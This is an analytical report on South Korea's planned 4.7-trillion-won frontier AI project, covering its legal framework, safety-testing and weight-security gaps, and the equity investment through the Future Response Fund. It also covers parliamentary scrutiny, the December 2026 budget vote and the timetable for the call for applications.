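On 6 November the strategy committee decided that the South Korean government would amend the Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, to keep AI laws from overlapping or conflicting. The main exception is defence and national security, for which the committee wants separate legislation because the Basic Act does not cover them. The committee also created seven task forces, according to Park Jong-jin's *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설* (2026).

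The exception matters for the frontier AI project because Bae defends the project partly on security grounds. If the armed forces or the intelligence service used a Korean frontier model, that use would fall outside the Act until parliament passed the separate law. The Act also never uses the word "cybersecurity" and has no specific measures against hacking, according to the CSIS analysis.

Ten days after the committee's decision, critics at an event in Seoul said the civilian rules had problems too. According to *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (Kim Dong-won, 2026), they complained that it was unclear who had to fulfil which duties, and that the law lacked adequate procedures for deciding who is responsible and compensating victims when an AI acts by itself and causes an accident. Both gaps would be serious for a frontier model, which one company may build, another adapt and a third turn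 into an agent.

### The AI Safety Institute and the project's own terms

The AI Safety Institute is the obvious body to test a Korean frontier model. CSIS lists its tasks as safety evaluation, policy research, technology development, standards and international cooperation, and reported that it had 14 staff before the Act took effect. It may have grown, but 14 people could hardly do all of that and also examine a frontier model properly. At the salary of 250 million won used earlier for researchers, ten times as many staff would cost an extra 32 billion won a year, less than one percent of the price of the GPUs.

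In September its head, Kim Myung-joo, gave a reason to hurry. He said people would find it increasingly hard to follow how AI reasons, which would make it difficult to establish responsibility once such AI was in weapons and other machines. He also warned that distrust of powerful AI could eventually threaten the industry, which is a better argument for slowing down than most of those in Bae's post.

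Bae promised in the post to prepare the frontier AI project without a hitch. But reports of the post mention no required safety test for the model, no standard for protecting its weights from theft and no condition for releasing them. By early October officials had described the project's chips, budget, target and timetable, but reports of those plans mention none of these either.

The developer would need to protect the weights from the first day of training. North Korean hackers are among the state-backed groups that already use AI in their attacks, according to the CSIS paper. Anyone who steals the weights gets the model without any safeguards that the developer adds to its own service. Release matters just as much if the ministry follows the foundation model project's rule and asks for open weights, because the developer could not undo it.

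The ministry could deal with either problem without a new law. If the state invests in a developer, it can make outside testing, protection of the weights and a decision on release part of the contract. It can also ask for evaluators inside the company, as Amodei proposed. The state has the most bargaining power before it hands over the GPUs.

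## September to December 2026: the investment plan, parliament and the budget vote

The budget proposal that the cabinet approved on 1 September 2026 gave the science ministry 9.42 trillion won (about $7 billion) for AI in 2027, 84 percent more than in 2026. According to Seo, this was 57 percent of the whole government's planned AI spending, which implies a total of about 16.5 trillion won. The ministry's largest item was 5.59 trillion won for top-level AI models and technology, most of it for the frontier AI project.

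A week later the government said it would make an equity investment of 4.7 trillion won with money from the new Future Response Fund, according to Edaily's *정부, 국산 프론티어급 AI 개발에 4.7조 출자* (2026).

### Why the figures differ

Sources put the cost of the frontier AI project at 4.6, 4.65 or 4.7 trillion won, but these figures cover much the same money.

| Item in the proposal | Billion won | Running total |
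|---|---|---|
| 10,000 Vera Rubin-class GPUs | 3,850 | 3,850 |
| About a trillion tokens of training data | 800 | 4,650 |
| Programme for frontier talent in generative AI | 25 | 4,675 |

The GPUs and the data come to 4.65 trillion won, and the talent programme brings the total to 4.675 trillion. Some people round this up to 4.7 trillion and others round it down to 4.6 trillion. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, gets 4.7 trillion by rounding the amount for GPUs up to 3.9 trillion and adding 0.8 trillion for data. Vice Minister Ryu usually said "about 5 trillion". The 5.6 trillion won in some headlines includes about 0.9 trillion for other work, such as AI agents, smaller and more efficient models, and the security-specialised model.

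### A fund that depends on the chip boom

The Future Response Fund receives domestic tax revenue, such as corporate and income tax, that exceeds the long-run trend. Because of the boom in memory chips, the government expected an excess of 158.5 trillion won in 2027, nearly a fifth of all planned state spending. Budget minister Park Hong-keun told legislators on 8 October that the government did not want to spend all of this money in a single year, as Son (2026) reports in *박홍근 "반도체 호황 재원, 청년·성장동력에 투자"*. The fund therefore saves some of the windfall for years when tax revenue falls and invests the rest.

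It has a central account that holds the money and four accounts that spend it on young people, growth industries, the regions, and education and talent. The growth account pays for AI. It can buy shares and make loans as well as give grants, according to Lee Na-yeon's *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다* (2026).

Korea earns the money for the project by selling memory to the companies in the AI race, and plans to spend over 80 percent of the frontier investment on GPUs that contain such memory. This makes the project affordable now but dependent on the chip cycle. Lim (2026) reports in *201.5조 '미래대응기금' 닻 올렸지만…2029년 초과세수 끊기면 나랏빚 우려* that the National Assembly Budget Office expects above-trend revenue in 2027 and 2028 but none in 2029 or 2030. The GPUs will be due for replacement in about 2031. If the world's AI companies cut their spending before then, the state will collect less tax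 from chips just as its developer finds it harder to sell AI.

The fund should still have savings at that point. It will put aside 129.2 trillion won in 2027, more than 30 times the cost of the planned cluster. But programmes such as support for young people need money every year, and a government short of revenue may find them harder to cut than a second cluster.

Legislators worried more about parliament's control of the fund. In August, members of the opposition People Power Party warned that the fund could become the government's "pocket money" or a permanent supplementary budget. Members of the ruling Democratic Party supported the fund but wanted parliament to keep its power to review the spending, according to Park Yoon-ho's *100조 미래대응기금 '쌈짓돈' 우려…여야 한목소리 "국회 통제 필요"* (2026).

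Others thought the fund had little to do with the future. Lim and Lee (2026), in *45조 미래대응기금, AI보다 현금지원에 1.6조 더 쏟았다*, counted over 7 trillion won for child allowances, youth savings schemes, a rural basic income and similar support, 1.6 trillion more than for AI. That puts AI spending at somewhat over 5 trillion won, most of it presumably for the frontier AI project.

### Shares instead of a grant

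As Bae had suggested in July, the state would own part of the developer instead of giving it a grant. Other research programmes will get equity investment too. Jeong (2026), in *내년 정부 연구개발(R&D) 예산, 39조4000억 확정*, describes the idea as a cycle in which the state invests, recovers the money and reinvests it.

Private investors also have to put in money, but Ryu said only that their investment should correspond to the state's. In parliament, the opposition legislator Park Jeong-ha cited 11 trillion won of private money alongside 5 trillion from the state. The state will own half of the developer if private investors match it one for one, and 31 percent if the amounts are those Park cited.

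Suppose the investors set up a new company with one class of shares and no assets except the money they put in. The table shows what each side gains or loses, in trillions of won, if the company's value falls to a quarter of the amount invested or rises to twice that amount.

| Arrangement | State's share | Worth a quarter: state | Worth a quarter: private | Worth double: state | Worth double: private |
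|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State grant of 5, private investment of 5 | none | −5 | −2.5 | −5 | +15 |
| State invests 5, private investors 5 | 50% | −3.75 | −3.75 | +5 | +5 |
| State invests 5, private investors 11 | 31% | −3.75 | −8.25 | +5 | +11 |

The state would get none of its money back from a grant, even if the company did very well. If it bought shares instead, its gain or loss would be the same at either matching ratio. More private money would give the developer more to spend but leave the state with less control. Korean company law requires a two-thirds vote for major decisions such as a merger, so the state could block one by itself with half the shares but would fall just short with 31 percent. This matters if the state wants a lasting say over who can buy the company or what happens to the model's weights.

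Private investors may also ask the state to take the first losses. If the state agreed to this in the one-for-one case and the company's value fell to a quarter, private investors would lose 2.5 trillion won and the state would lose all 5 trillion won it put in, as much as if it had given the money as a grant.

The company would also have to earn a lot just to keep its value. Most of the state's money would go into GPUs, which would lose about 960 billion won in value each year if they last four years. As a shareholder, the state couldn't count on getting its money back unless the company found many paying customers.

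### Why would a company invest?

The target makes it hard to find those customers, because anyone can download China's top open-weight models for free. A Korean developer could charge for a similar model only if its customers needed one made outside China and the United States. Ministries, the armed forces and banks are the most likely buyers. If the state also requires open weights, any Korean cloud company could offer the model without paying to train it.

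Companies therefore need to know the terms before they can decide whether to invest. In mid-October, Yoo (2026) complained in *4.7조 쏟는 프론티어 AI, 청사진은 아직···기업 참여 유인 어디에* that it was still unclear what companies could expect from taking part.

Matching the state's investment is even harder for startups. That investment is about 200 times what Motif had raised by the time it joined the foundation model project. A startup could realistically take part only with much richer partners, and Ryu did talk about an "anchor company" with others around it.

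Foreign investors could supply some of the money, but Ryu said on 2 October that the ministry had not yet seriously considered whether to allow them. A large foreign shareholder would be awkward for a project whose main benefit is independence. A small one without a veto would do much less harm and might make it easier to raise 11 trillion won.

The ministry also hadn't decided whether to create a special purpose company. A new company would keep ownership simple, since each investor's share would depend on what it put in, and a failure would not endanger anyone's existing business. If the state bought into an existing developer, the two sides would have to agree on what that developer was worth. For example, if it was worth 10 trillion won and took in 5 trillion each from the state and private investors, the state would get 25 percent. But an existing developer already has a team, while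 a special purpose company would have to recruit its engineers, and its parent companies may prefer to keep their best people.

Ahn Se-jun reports that the state-owned Korea Development Bank has to carry out a financial review because the state would be buying shares. The review is a sensible check on whether the business plan is realistic, but a bank normally judges whether an investment will be profitable. The government's best arguments for this one are security and independence, which don't appear in a company's accounts. A strict review might therefore reject a project the country has good reasons to want, while a lenient one would add little. It would help if the ministry first said how much money it was willing to lose for those benefits.

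### Who decided, and where are the records?

At the legislature's annual autumn audit of the ministries, Park Jeong-ha of the People Power Party asked Bae on 6 October who had decided to invest 4.6 trillion won, and where and how, and demanded the meeting records. Bae answered that he had proposed the project himself and had discussed it with the finance authorities and the presidential office. He said some of the minutes had not been written up because the project was still at the ideas stage (Seo, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의"*).

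Park tried again on 23 October, complaining that the ministry had not even produced the internal document in which officials formally propose a project (Seo, 2026, *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*). Bae said officials had kept minutes of some discussions but not others, and that he had handed over everything on the official record.

That is a poor answer for a project that takes up half the ministry's AI budget. Written records should show, for example, why the ministry asked for 10,000 GPUs rather than 5,000 or 20,000. Bae's July estimate was for a model like Mythos, and the ministry has since adopted a different target.

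Bae also said that the project was not a presidential order and that he had not heard the president's reaction directly. The first claim is plausible, because Bae called for frontier models in May and President Lee took up the subject only in July. The second is harder to understand, because Lee told Bae at the July briefing that the state should buy the GPUs as quickly as possible. Bae may have meant that Lee had not commented to him on the later investment plan.

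### Favouritism and pressure on companies

Park argued that a company with 16 trillion won of capital could give a particular group a monopoly. Bae replied that the ministry had changed its plan to avoid this problem. It had considered having the two finalists of the foundation model project build the frontier models. But each finalist was due to get about 1,000 GPUs, while the frontier AI project would provide 10,000 or more. Bae thought people would accuse the ministry of handing everything to particular companies, so the ministry decided to hold a separate open call and invest through equity instead of giving grants.

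Both changes help, because other companies can apply and the public gets shares in return for its money. But one developer or group would still receive most of the resources, and the state would have a financial reason to favour it. As a shareholder, the government would gain if ministries bought AI from this developer instead of a rival such as Upstage, though part of that gain would only be taxpayers' money coming back to them. The open call can't remove this conflict of interest, but the state could reduce it by having people outside the science ministry manage its shares.

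Park also worried that the government would press companies to provide the 11 trillion won. The ministry regulates telecoms companies and allocates GPUs to AI developers, so some of the most likely investors would find it hard to refuse. Nobody has shown that officials have pressured any company. It would be reassuring if investors that need nothing from the ministry put in money on the same terms.

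### The draft budget of 29 May

Park also asked why the ministry would not release the draft budget that it had reportedly sent to the finance authorities on 29 May, the day of Bae's press conference. Bae said that the finance authorities objected because parliament had never received such a draft, but that Park's office could come and read it.

Every ministry has to submit its budget request by the end of May, so the date itself is weak evidence. It matters more whether the draft included money for a frontier model. If it did, Bae had already asked for the money when he told the public that the government was still building a consensus. If not, the ministry put together a request for 4.65 trillion won in about three months. The second possibility fits better with Ryu's account that the ministry was still asking companies and experts what to do until mid-June.

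### The vote of 2 December

Parliament passed the 2027 budget on 2 December, the legal deadline, by 181 votes to 34, with 36 abstentions. Park Yoon-ho's *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증* (2026) calls the Future Response Fund the biggest point of dispute. On the morning of the vote, the two main parties had agreed to create the fund but cut its spending on projects by 6.4 trillion won.

The science ministry's final figures come from Park Soo-hyung (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 예산 29.7조 확정...AI에 9.4조 투입*.

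| Trillion won | Proposed in September | Passed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state budget | 820.9 | 825.0 |
| Science ministry | 29.65 | 29.73 |
| Science ministry's AI budget | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| GPUs, data and talent for a top-level model | 4.675 | 4.6, as the ministry announced it |
| Future Response Fund, total | 162.3 | 201.5 |
| Fund's spending on projects | 45.4 | 39.0 |
| Fund's savings | 104.4 | 129.2 |

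The frontier AI project kept all or nearly all of its proposed funding. The December figures give 4.6 trillion won, which is probably the proposed 4.675 trillion truncated to one decimal place, because Park Jeong-ha was already using the 4.6 trillion figure in early October, before parliament had changed anything. A small cut is still possible. The project will take about a third of the fund's growth account, which came to 13.7 trillion won.

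Taxpayers will still pay for most of what was cut from the fund, because parliament moved 11 projects worth 6.9 trillion won to other parts of the budget, including payments for marriages, births and children. It then added five new projects, such as repairs to old school buildings. Overall, the fund grew, mainly because the government added excess tax revenue from 2026.

Parliament tightened its control slightly. The government had wanted the power to change the fund's major spending items by up to 30 percent without a vote, but parliament lowered the limit to 20 percent. If the frontier investment counts as a single item of 4.65 trillion won, the government can still add or remove up to 930 billion won without a vote, enough to buy about 2,400 Rubin GPUs.

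Parliament had less control over the terms of the investment because it approved the money before the ministry published them. Choi Dong-won, who heads AI infrastructure policy at the ministry, had said in October that officials could not announce the details until the budget was final. This may be normal procedure, but legislators therefore voted without knowing what the state would own, who its partners would be or what would count as success.

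### Borrowing to invest

Economists disagreed about the fund. In Park Kwang-on's *825조 예산, 미래기금 손봤지만…"빚 내 쌓는 구조 여전" vs "합리적 절충"* (2026), Hwang Sung-hyun of Incheon National University criticises the government for adding to the national debt while building up large savings, at a time when tax revenue is rising quickly. Hong Woo-hyung of Dongguk University thinks the state is putting taxpayers' money into risky assets and should first reduce the debt and prepare for future pensions. Others considered the final version a reasonable compromise because it pays for changes the economy needs and gives parliament more control than the original did.

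The cost of borrowing is a minor issue for the frontier AI project, although shares in an AI developer are a risky asset. At an interest rate of 3 percent, using the 4.65 trillion won to repay debt instead would save the state about 140 billion won a year. The GPUs alone will lose nearly seven times that much in value each year. The case for buying them therefore depends mainly on whether a Korean frontier model is worth that loss, and this would be true even if the state had already saved the money.

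### What industry and universities asked for

The day after the vote, people from industry and universities talked more about who would buy Korean AI than about building a model. *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"* (Kim Dong-won, 2026) quotes Ko Byung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, who said the government should become the first customer of Korean AI companies. Ko wanted ministries to build as few public chatbots as possible and buy commercial Korean services, so that startups could show other customers a record of sales. Kim Dong-hwan of 42Maru also hoped the state would create early demand. He wanted the government to judge the budget by how many companies grew and how much value they created with AI, rather than by the amount spent.

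This advice addresses the project's weakest point, its shortage of obvious customers. But if ministries buy mainly from the company the state partly owns, its sales will be poor evidence of its model's quality, and the startups Ko wants to help will lose business. The state could reduce both problems by letting companies compete for each contract and publishing the results.

Several people also feared that large companies and institutes would get most of the money. Park Ji-hwan of ThinkforBL said the government should correct gaps in support caused by lopsided budgets. Ko proposed that the ministry publish its GPU allocation rules early and reserve some GPUs for small companies and university laboratories. Reserving the state's older GPUs would be better, since every thousand Rubins taken from the frontier cluster would cut its computing power by a tenth.

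Chae Hyo-geun, vice-chair of the Korea IT Service Industry Association, saw little in the budget for software companies, which turn models into working services. Kim Kee-eung, a KAIST professor who heads the national AI research hub, feared that the government would invest too little in original research. He accepted that catching up mattered but asked the government to consider young researchers and students too. Both concerns also apply to the frontier AI project, which needs software that people will pay for and, within a few years, newly trained engineers.

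### The timetable

The vote allowed the call for applications to go ahead. As of 5 December, three days later, there was no news that the call had opened or that any company had declared a bid.

| Date | Planned step |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Call for applications for the frontier AI project |
| End of January 2027 | Third stage of the foundation model project ends |
| Mid-February 2027 | Ministry evaluates the three teams and chooses two finalists |
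| February 2027 at the earliest | Ministry chooses where to invest in the frontier AI project |
| As soon as possible afterwards | Development of the frontier model begins |

An industry expert who had reviewed for the foundation model project told Lee Na-yeon that companies were bound to be confused, because the new call would open before the old evaluation had finished. LG, SK Telecom and Upstage would have to prepare their bids while building models for the third evaluation. Two of them might want to bid together while still competing to avoid elimination. Naver and Motif would have more time.

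The Korea Development Bank's review could also delay the start, and officials have not said whether the review will come before or after the ministry's choice. In 2025, the ministry chose the five winners of the foundation model project about six weeks after issuing its call. The frontier bidders may have about two months, but they also have to find several trillion won.
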